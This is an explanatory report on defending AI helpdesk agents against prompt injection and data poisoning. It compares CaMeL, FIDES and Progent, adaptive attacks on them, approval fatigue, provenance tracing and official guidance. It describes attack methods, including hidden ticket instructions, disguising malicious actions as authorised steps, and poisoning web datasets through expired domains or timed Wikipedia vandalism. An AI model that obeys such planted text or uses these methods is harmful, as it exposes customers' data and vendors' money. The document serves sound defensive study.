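CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, builds on the "Dual LLM" design that Willison proposed in April 2023. In that design, a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text. The privileged model never receives the untrusted text, and it refers to the quarantined model's answers by name without receiving their contents.

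Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that DeepMind found a flaw in this design. If the privileged model asks for the email address in a document, hidden instructions can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. The privileged model will then send a message there without having seen anything suspicious. The attacker has changed a value that the plan uses without changing the plan itself.

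CaMeL therefore tracks the values too. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter runs it and tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from a value inherits its tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a rule that allows or refuses the call based on those tags.

Take the furniture retailer. A stranger writes in, quotes the number of another shopper's order and asks for the invoice, which shows that shopper's name and home address. The ticket also contains hidden instructions to export the archive of past tickets. The support worker notices nothing odd and tells the agent to send the customer the invoice at the address given in the ticket. From that request alone, the privileged model writes a plan:

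| Step | Result | Tags that matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the ticket | The message | Source: an outsider |
| 2. Have the quarantined model find the order number | An order number | Source: an outsider |
| 3. Have the quarantined model find the address | An email address | Source: an outsider |
| 4. Fetch the invoice | The invoice | Readers: staff, and the customer named on the order |
| 5. Send the invoice to the address | Refused | The address does not belong to a permitted reader |

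The instruction to export the archive has no effect because the privileged model never receives it, the quarantined model has no tool to carry it out, and the plan has no export step. The interpreter blocks step 5 because the retailer's rule allows an invoice to be sent only to people with permission to read it, and the stranger's address isn't the one on the order. The interpreter can then ask the worker to approve or cancel the message.

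The interpreter would refuse whether hidden instructions had fooled the quarantined model or the model had correctly copied what the stranger wrote. It would also refuse a genuine customer who had changed email address, and the worker would have to resolve that.

In a test on AgentDojo, OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, a loss of about seven of the 97 user tasks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. A helpdesk might lose more tasks, because many of its requests amount to "deal with this ticket", and nobody can plan the steps for that without reading the ticket. Open requests like this were also the easiest to attack in tests by Ma and colleagues.

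CaMeL detects a missing approval only when the program reaches the step that needs it, after the earlier steps have run. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends the design by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. If some path through the plan breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. It can also express requirements that CaMeL's rules cannot, such as that an agent must eventually close every ticket it opens. It sometimes rejects safe plans because it allows for loops to run any number of times. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to systems of several agents, where instructions planted in a database can pass from one agent to another.

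### FIDES

FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes and checks labels at each step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives the simplest form of the labels: one marks data as trusted or untrusted, the other as public or secret. A more detailed secrecy label lists the people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people who may read both may read the result:

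$$\text{readers}(x \text{ combined with } y) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

At the retailer, staff and the customer may read the order record, but only staff may read the internal notes. A draft that uses both therefore carries the label "staff only", and the code will not send it to the customer.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes two basic rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the choice. It may send data through a channel only if everyone on that channel is allowed to read it.

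The first rule, as written, would severely limit a helpdesk agent. Once the agent reads a ticket, its whole context becomes untrusted, and it can take no consequential action for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a named variable that the main model does not read. A quarantined model can answer questions about the variable, and the code can limit the answer to yes or no. If the question is whether a ticket asks for a delivery date, an attacker might force a "yes" but could not add a new instruction to the answer. A tenant can reasonably decide to let the agent act on an answer this limited.

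Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An undefended agent carried out 152 injected tasks. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes for FIDES, and the researchers rejected all three after reading the records. For example, the scoring had counted some attempts that the checks had actually blocked. The cost shows up in ordinary work with no attack:

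| AgentDojo setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average task completion across the four settings fell from 84% to 50%. This drop is much larger than CaMeL's, but CaMeL ran on a reasoning model. When Costa and colleagues switched FIDES to the reasoning model o1, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are designed to prevent.

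The zero also depends on how the researchers labeled the data. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so they marked every field used in at least one of its attacks as untrusted. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but a helpdesk vendor might not label the right fields, because it won't have a list of future attacks to work from.

In May 2026, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* announced FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. In the worked example, an agent reads a public bug report containing hidden instructions to post a file of passwords. The agent may read the file, but the code then labels the session private and blocks the agent from posting a public comment. Microsoft gives no measurements. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* also describes prototypes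 based on its coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI and on the Model Context Protocol.

### Progent

A vendor has to rebuild its agent to use CaMeL and adopt a new planner to use FIDES. Progent sits between an existing agent and its tools, so the vendor can leave the agent unchanged.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against written rules about the tool and its arguments. One rule might let the agent look up only order 4417, and another might forbid refunds above €100. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it and sends the agent the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

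Writing rules for every request by hand would be hopeless, so a language model writes them from the user's request before the agent has read anything untrusted. The agent may then learn something that calls for new rules, and the model proposes an update. At this point an attacker can get in, because the model may now be reading the attacker's text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the old rules $P$ with the proposed rules $P'$. If $A(P)$ is the set of tool calls that $P$ allows, the update takes effect automatically only when

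$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

An update to the rules needs approval unless it only removes permissions. If malicious text in a ticket causes the model that writes the rules to permit a refund, the solver that checks the update will detect the new permission even though the model missed the attack.

With GPT-4o as the agent's model, 39.9% of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every new permission, so these figures don't depend on good human judgement. The initial rules, without any updates, cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the rules and every request for new permissions, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates involved new permissions, so such reviews need not take much time.

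On ASB, most of the successful attacks used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too. The AgentDojo figure excludes two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Progent isn't meant to stop those, because the user asked the agent to book a hotel.

Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, and to the coding agent OpenHands. Around 1% of attacks succeeded in each. The agent software was real, but the tasks and attacks still came from AgentDojo.

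### Progent against an adaptive attacker

Fixed benchmarks overstated how well the trained defences and detectors worked, so Progent's good score may be misleading too. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe tested Progent with an attack designed to get around it. Their text presented the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

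| AgentDojo setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This result is encouraging but establishes very little. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that ignored every attack in the office setting even with no defence, so only the banking and Slack settings could show whether the defence helped. Each setting used only eight user tasks. The researchers got similar results in all three runs, which shows that the measurement is stable but not whether the defence would work against other attacks.

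The adaptive attack also did worse on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its polite disguise made the agent itself less likely to obey. If so, the test used a weaker attack, and the 2.6% is not evidence that Progent would stop a stronger one. They tried neither automated optimisation, which broke many of the older defences, nor an attack that uses only permitted tools. The researchers are frank about these limits, but LaunchSafe builds products on this kind of defence.

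In this test, Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about fifteen times as many model calls. Shi and colleagues had reported almost no loss with GPT-4o, so the problem may be that a small model writes poor rules.

Ma and colleagues provide somewhat better evidence. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, five defences had kept the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks near zero. Their adaptive attacker did better against all of them except Progent. It didn't know which defence it faced, so the test doesn't cover a determined expert with full knowledge. Progent could still plausibly hold up better than a detector, because an attacker can beat a detector with new wording, but to beat Progent the attacker has to obtain a permission or do harm with the permissions the agent already has.

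### What gets past working checks

The three designs control actions, so they do little to prevent false text. A hostile document can make a quarantined model write a misleading summary, which the code then delivers as planned. The CaMeL paper excludes this attack from its goals. At the helpdesk, a ticket might make the summary falsely state that a manager has already promised a refund, and the worker could then issue it personally without any rule blocking it.

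An attacker can also misuse an action that the rules allow. If the agent may refund up to €100 for damaged goods, an attacker can write a ticket arguing for €99. A vendor can reduce the loss with a lower limit or a daily cap, but whoever writes a ticket still has some influence over any decision the agent bases on it.

The checks fail when labels are wrong. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all treat the user's request as trusted, but a worker may have pasted a stranger's text into it. An order record looks like internal data but can contain a delivery note typed by the shopper. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, a tool that the developer forgets to label counts as trusted and public, which is the most dangerous default. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead. A helpdesk with dozens of connected applications should surely treat them as untrusted, although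 an overlooked tool would then cause blocked requests until somebody labelled it.

Information can leak even when it is never sent. Suppose a plan requests a quote from an outside courier only when an internal note marks the customer as important. The courier never sees the note, but can infer what it says from whether the request arrives. This is a side channel, like the response times of a shared cache. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in CaMeL itself, one of which leaks information through whether the program stops with an error. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such leaks in FIDES, because doing so would forbid almost any outside call after the agent had read private data. These channels usually carry little information at a time, so they are a greater risk to a password than to a long document.

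Rules that limit an AI feature are hard to set, especially in shared software, where each customer may need different ones. One retailer lets staff refund anything under €100, another requires a manager's approval, and a third has different rules for each country. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he still hasn't fully figured out Amazon's permission system, and he is nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. *AgentDyn*, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, documents trouble with assigning rules in Progent and CaMeL, and cases where the defences blocked legitimate work.

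Progent's layers of fixed rules are a partial answer. A lower layer can add restrictions but cannot permit anything a higher layer forbids. The helpdesk vendor could write the top layer for all tenants, for example by forbidding any message that contains another customer's records. Each tenant could then add limits on refunds, and the language model would write rules only for the single request. Most tenants would probably never change the defaults, so their safety would depend on the vendor's choices.

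### Approval by habit

When a rule can't settle a case, all three designs can ask a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) contains the best public measurement of how well this works. Claude Code, a coding agent, traditionally asked developers to approve its commands, and they approved 97% of the requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the commands were presumably safe.

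Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study that didn't reveal what it was measuring. During each session, the software replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also published the study to justify replacing approval requests with an automatic check. But the decline within a session is hard to explain by anything except habit, and a support worker who approves replies all day is in a similar position.

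The automatic check, a classifier that reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. It is again a detector, but it judges what the agent is about to do as well as what a stranger wrote. The AI safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. In another outside test, none of 720 prompt injections succeeded against recent Claude models with the check on. But only 0.09% had succeeded with it off, so the result is much stronger evidence of the models' own resistance than of the check's effectiveness.

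People pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of the individual commands. They may have just disliked the plans, but a plan at least gives them something to judge. A helpdesk could ask a worker for approval once, before the agent starts, and show the recipient, the amount and the records involved. Rules could handle routine requests, so that a worker sees a few unusual ones a week instead of fifty requests a day.

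### Layers in Google Workspace

Commercial products combine these measures with others that try to recognise hostile text. Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, is among the better documented. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the product's defences against injections aimed at Gemini, its built-in assistant.

Some of the layers are fixed rules: user confirmation, URL sanitization, and policies on which tools the assistant may use one after another. A central policy engine holds their settings, so Google can respond to a new attack by changing the configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Other layers use machine learning. Google collects attacks from its own testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports, generates variants of them, and uses the variants to improve its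 detectors and Gemini.

Gavish reports that this training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but gives no rate for any layer or for the whole. The only percentage in the account, a 75% boost to the generation of synthetic data, concerns how fast Google can produce test cases. The nearest public measurements come from other products and from research:

| Layer in Workspace | Nearest public measurement |
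|---|---|
| User confirmation | Testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding study |
| Cleaning of web addresses | No success rate; repeated bypasses of similar filters in Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Policies on sequences of tools | No direct equivalent; Progent's rules for single calls cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo |
| Detectors | Adaptive attacks beat published classifiers 71% to more than 90% of the time |
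| Training of Gemini | 2.4% and 4.3% attack success for two Gemini 4 models in PromptArmor's test |

These figures can't be multiplied to estimate Workspace's overall risk, because they come from different attacks and one message may get past several layers for the same reason, as the EchoLeak email did at Microsoft. Only a test of the whole product would measure that risk. Google already runs such tests, simulating attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a given defence. It has not published the results, so a company choosing between Workspace and a competitor can't compare the two.

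## Tracing where data came from

Some false or hostile text will get past every measure described so far. The vendor then has to find it, remove it and repair whatever it affected. The provenance of a piece of data is its history, including where it came from, who could change it and what they did to it. Without a record of provenance, someone may have to search by hand through everything the AI feature has read.

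### What to record

For a help article, the vendor should record the source, the tenant, the author's account, and the time and content of every change. It should also list everything that has used each version, including search indexes, answers, saved memories and training sets. Helpdesks and wikis commonly keep an edit history, so a vendor is more likely to lack the list of uses, which it needs for recovery.

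For each vote on an answer, the vendor needs to record the tenant, the account, the time, the answer and the version of the model that wrote it. Otherwise it can't cap one customer's influence or discard votes from an account that later proves to be fake. For each training set, it needs to record the exact items, the filters it applied, the model it started from and the model that resulted.

Privacy measures can make it harder to keep records of where data came from. Atlassian's steps to anonymise shared training data, for example, make a malicious tenant's contributions harder to find later, although its promise to retrain models after an opt-out suggests it keeps some link between data and tenants. A vendor could number each item and store the key that connects numbers to tenants in a separate, restricted place. Tenants must also be kept from seeing each other's records, which show who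 wrote what and could leak between tenants as a shared log can.

### One false article, from discovery to recovery

Suppose that the retailer's help article gave a return limit of 30 days until 4 March, when somebody changed it to 90. On 20 April a support worker notices a refund for a table that the shopper had owned for eleven weeks, and reports the AI draft that offered it. The vendor's log lists the documents in that draft's context, and one of them is the article. Its record looks like this:

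| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and tenant | The furniture retailer's own help centre |
| Author of the change | An employee's account, from an unfamiliar device |
| Time | 4 March, 22:40 |
| Change | Return limit from 30 to 90 days; earlier version kept |
| Answers that used it | 212 drafts, of which staff sent 140 |
| Search index | The article, and 140 solved tickets that repeat the false limit |
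| Training | The retailer's own reply model, tuned on 1 April |

An administrator removes the article from the search index and restores the earlier version. This should take effect within a minute or so, as it did when RoyChowdhury and colleagues deleted their false report from Copilot's store. The administrator also locks the employee's account and checks everything else it changed since early March, since an attacker with a working login may have changed more than one article.

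The 140 solved tickets are easy to overlook, but if they stay in the index, the next search about returns will find many documents with the 90-day figure and one with the 30-day figure. Removing the article alone might therefore change nothing. The vendor can use the list of answers to remove those tickets from the index in one operation and keep them in the archive. It also has to delete any memories an assistant saved from the same conversations.

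The reply model is harder to repair, because nobody can isolate the effect of the 140 replies in its parameters. The vendor can go back to the model it used before 1 April, which is quick if it kept a copy, but the retailer then loses whatever the newer model learned from legitimate tickets. Later, the vendor can retrain on the same data without the 140 replies and test the new model with questions about returns while the search is switched off.

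This model may never have learned the false limit. Hillel and colleagues mostly failed to plant facts that came up in open-ended answers. But if nobody recorded which training runs included the tickets, the vendor would have to distrust every model it had trained since 4 March. If all tenants shared the model, every customer would have to revert to the old version because of one retailer's article.

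Some of the damage has no technical fix. The retailer has told 140 shoppers that they have 90 days, and it must decide whether to honour that.

### Unchanged, attributable and true

People often call data "verified" without saying whether they checked that it is unchanged since some earlier time, that its source is known, or that its content is true.

A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, supports the first claim. Changing a single digit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint when a modern method such as SHA-256 is used. A digital signature supports the second claim. The author's software combines the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

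Neither has any bearing on truth. Consider the false article:

| Claim | Check | Result for the false article |
|---|---|---|
| It is unchanged since 4 March | Hash | Passes |
| It came from the employee's account | Signature | Passes, because the attacker was using that account |
| Returns are possible for 90 days | Someone who knows the policy reads it | Fails |

The signature is still useful because investigators can use it to trace the article to the account. But a vendor that showed users a "verified" badge next to the article would have made the attack more convincing.

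*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends that whoever changes a data set sign the new version, and that the history be kept in a signed, append-only ledger. Developers should check the database's certificate before each training run and abort the run if the check fails. The agencies accept that signed information about a file's origin cannot prove that its content is true. They also note that old data sometimes has to be deleted, which is difficult if the ledger is permanent. A helpdesk vendor could keep only hashes and item numbers in the ledger, so that it can still delete a departing tenant's text.

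The same checks work for models, because they are also files. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires developers who pass model components to others to publish hashes for them. A vendor that downloads a free model can then confirm that nobody swapped the file on the way. This would not have exposed the agent in SilentCall, which secretly sent out credentials, because the attacker in that study was the publisher, so the signature would still have been valid. A vendor that rents its model through an online service has no file to check.

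It would be better to prove that a model came from particular data by a particular process. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US government catalogue of attacks and defences, explains that this is difficult because training involves randomness, which makes methods for verifying other kinds of program hard to apply. NIST calls protection against models poisoned by a supplier a critical open problem.

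### Web data that changes after listing

A hash is most useful when one party inspects the data and another downloads it later. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image collections whose publishers had released lists of web addresses, mostly with captions, instead of the images. Anyone who trained on a collection had to download the images again, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names had expired, and anyone who bought them could put different images under the old captions. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large collections, roughly the share that some earlier poisoning attacks had needed.

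The researchers proposed that publishers list a hash of each image and that downloaders discard any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten collections soon added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program behind 75% of the download requests they observed, but users have to turn it on. The 2025 guidance from NSA and its partners gives publishers and downloaders the same advice.

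The check stops this attack completely, but it also rejects images that have had harmless edits such as resizing or recompressing. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of the images still available. Looser fingerprints tolerate small edits, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker can design an image to fool them.

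A helpdesk that imports wiki pages has a milder form of the same problem. Staff routinely edit these pages, so a changed hash is normal. The vendor would do better to treat a mismatch as a new version, record who made the edit, and check the page again before indexing it.

Hashes don't help if the data was already bad when somebody collected it. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule, and if someone vandalizes an article shortly before it is copied, the vandalism can end up in the copy even if editors undo it an hour later. Without editing anything, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into the copies of 6.5% of English articles. The estimate ignores limits such as blocked accounts. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

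The remedy here is to wait before using new edits. Wikipedia editors undo about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would let through about a fifth as much vandalism as a five-minute delay. A retailer could likewise keep new help articles out of the index for a day, though it has far fewer people looking for mistakes than Wikipedia does.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

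A vendor that didn't log which documents each answer used can still work backwards from a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for this called RAGForensics. A user first reports a question and the wrong answer to it. The tool then runs the search again and takes the five closest texts. A language model checks whether each text pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. The tool sets aside the texts that do and searches again, until it has found five that don't.

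They tested it on three public question sets with two versions of PoisonedRAG and a third attack that planted instructions. They assumed a strong attacker who knew every text in the store and had direct access to the search and answering models. Each combination of attack and question set involved 50 wrong answers, with five planted texts per question. The ranges below cover all nine combinations.

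| Method | Honest texts wrongly flagged | Planted texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | 0.4–2.7% | 0–3.2% |
| Asking the answering model which texts it used | 0–2.6% | 0–33.3% |

The simpler method in the second row did about as well against planted instructions, missing at most 1.6% of them, but did worse against false statements, missing 17–33%. A vendor mainly worried about planted instructions could start with this method.

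RAGForensics examines about five honest texts per report, so at its worst rate it would wrongly flag an honest text about once every seven or eight reports. That is tolerable if a person reviews each flagged text, but not if the software deletes flagged texts automatically. Review also matters because the tool is designed not to check whether texts are true. If a user mistakenly reported the correct 30-day limit as an error, the tool would flag the genuine returns policy.

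Zhang and colleagues also designed two attacks specifically to deceive their tool. It still missed at most 4.7% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 4.3% of legitimate ones. These results are encouraging, but the tool's own designers wrote both attacks by hand. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked good in their designers' tests.

RAGForensics depends on somebody reporting the wrong answer. A shopper who hears that the limit is 90 days has no reason to complain, so the retailer must rely on its own staff to notice the error. Most reports will concern ordinary mistakes. To separate these from attacks, RAGForensics removes the suspect texts and reruns the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, it attributes the error to the model. It cannot trace attacks that only aim to make answers wrong at random, because such errors give it too little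 to match.

RAGForensics finds poisoned text without a provenance record, but it does not identify who wrote the text, which other answers repeated it, or which models trained on it. It should work well alongside provenance records, but Zhang and colleagues did not test the combination.

### Filtering and repairing training data

The NSA and its partners recommend removing, before each training run, examples that look statistically unusual. They give no detection rates and admit that prescribing exact methods for filtering at the scale of the web is impractical.

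Zhang and colleagues' results cast doubt on filtering for unusual text. They tried to find planted texts by measuring how improbable the wording was under a language model, and flagged anything more improbable than 90% of ordinary texts. In seven of nine tests, this filter either missed every planted text or flagged more than 70% of the legitimate ones. These were documents in a search index, but fluent false text is no easier to spot in a training set. Such filters are better suited to finding the rare strings that some backdoors use as triggers, provided the strings appear in the data in a form the filter can detect.

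Two other pieces of the agencies' advice are outdated or need qualifying. When there are few poisoned examples, they suggest adding clean data to outnumber them, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later in 2025 showed that this can fail. The agencies also suggest that sudden changes in a model's behaviour point to an attack, while slow ones are more likely to reflect ordinary changes in the data. But a dormant backdoor causes neither kind of change, and an attacker can deliberately make changes slowly.

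Hu and colleagues showed that further training on clean data is no more dependable for removing a backdoor. Restoring a version from before the poisoning avoids this problem, but the vendor needs old copies of its models and dates it can trust. If the base model is rented, the vendor can usually only switch to another version or supplier.

### What official guidance asks for

Four official texts are relevant to these records, and they differ in how binding they are. The NSA guidance is advisory. It recommends that companies adopting someone else's model ask for assurances that its training data contained no known compromised data, and that they strongly consider requiring formal certification. The word "known" limits the value of such an assurance, because a developer that never checked the data could honestly give it.

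NIST's catalogue, finalised in March 2025, describes tracing poisoned data to its source as an extra layer of defence for when others fail. The real poisoning cases it cites involve systems that kept learning from outsiders after release. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in 2016 after users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. On VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, people submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it. A record of who submitted what would be especially useful in such systems.

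ETSI's standard, adopted in December 2025, sets the most extensive record-keeping requirements. It replaced an April 2025 specification, and national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw anything that conflicted. Developers must keep an audit trail covering models, data sets and prompts. If they train on public data, they must document where it came from and how they obtained it. They should record at least the address of each page and when they collected it, so that they can later check whether a reported attack reached their data.

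The work of Carlini and colleagues shows that this minimum leaves a gap. An operator can't tell from an address and a time what the page contained at that moment, but could check with a hash or a stored copy. ETSI also says operators should be able to restore a "known good state", which for the retailer means the article from before 4 March and the model from before 1 April.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, available on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, is the only one of the four that is law. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that poison training data or ready-made model components. It does not specify a particular record, hash or signature. Systems that keep learning after release must also be designed to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs.

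These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as sorting job applications, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. According to Cooley, a law firm, the change took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems already on the market before the duties apply are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. An assistant that drafts replies about furniture probably isn't high-risk, so the retailer would have to ask for provenance records in its contract.

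Neither NSA nor ETSI provides data on how much such records reduce harm or shorten recovery. The argument for keeping them relies on reasoning like that in the returns example. A vendor could test that reasoning cheaply by planting a harmless false article in a test tenant, letting it spread for a month, and timing how long its staff take to find every copy.
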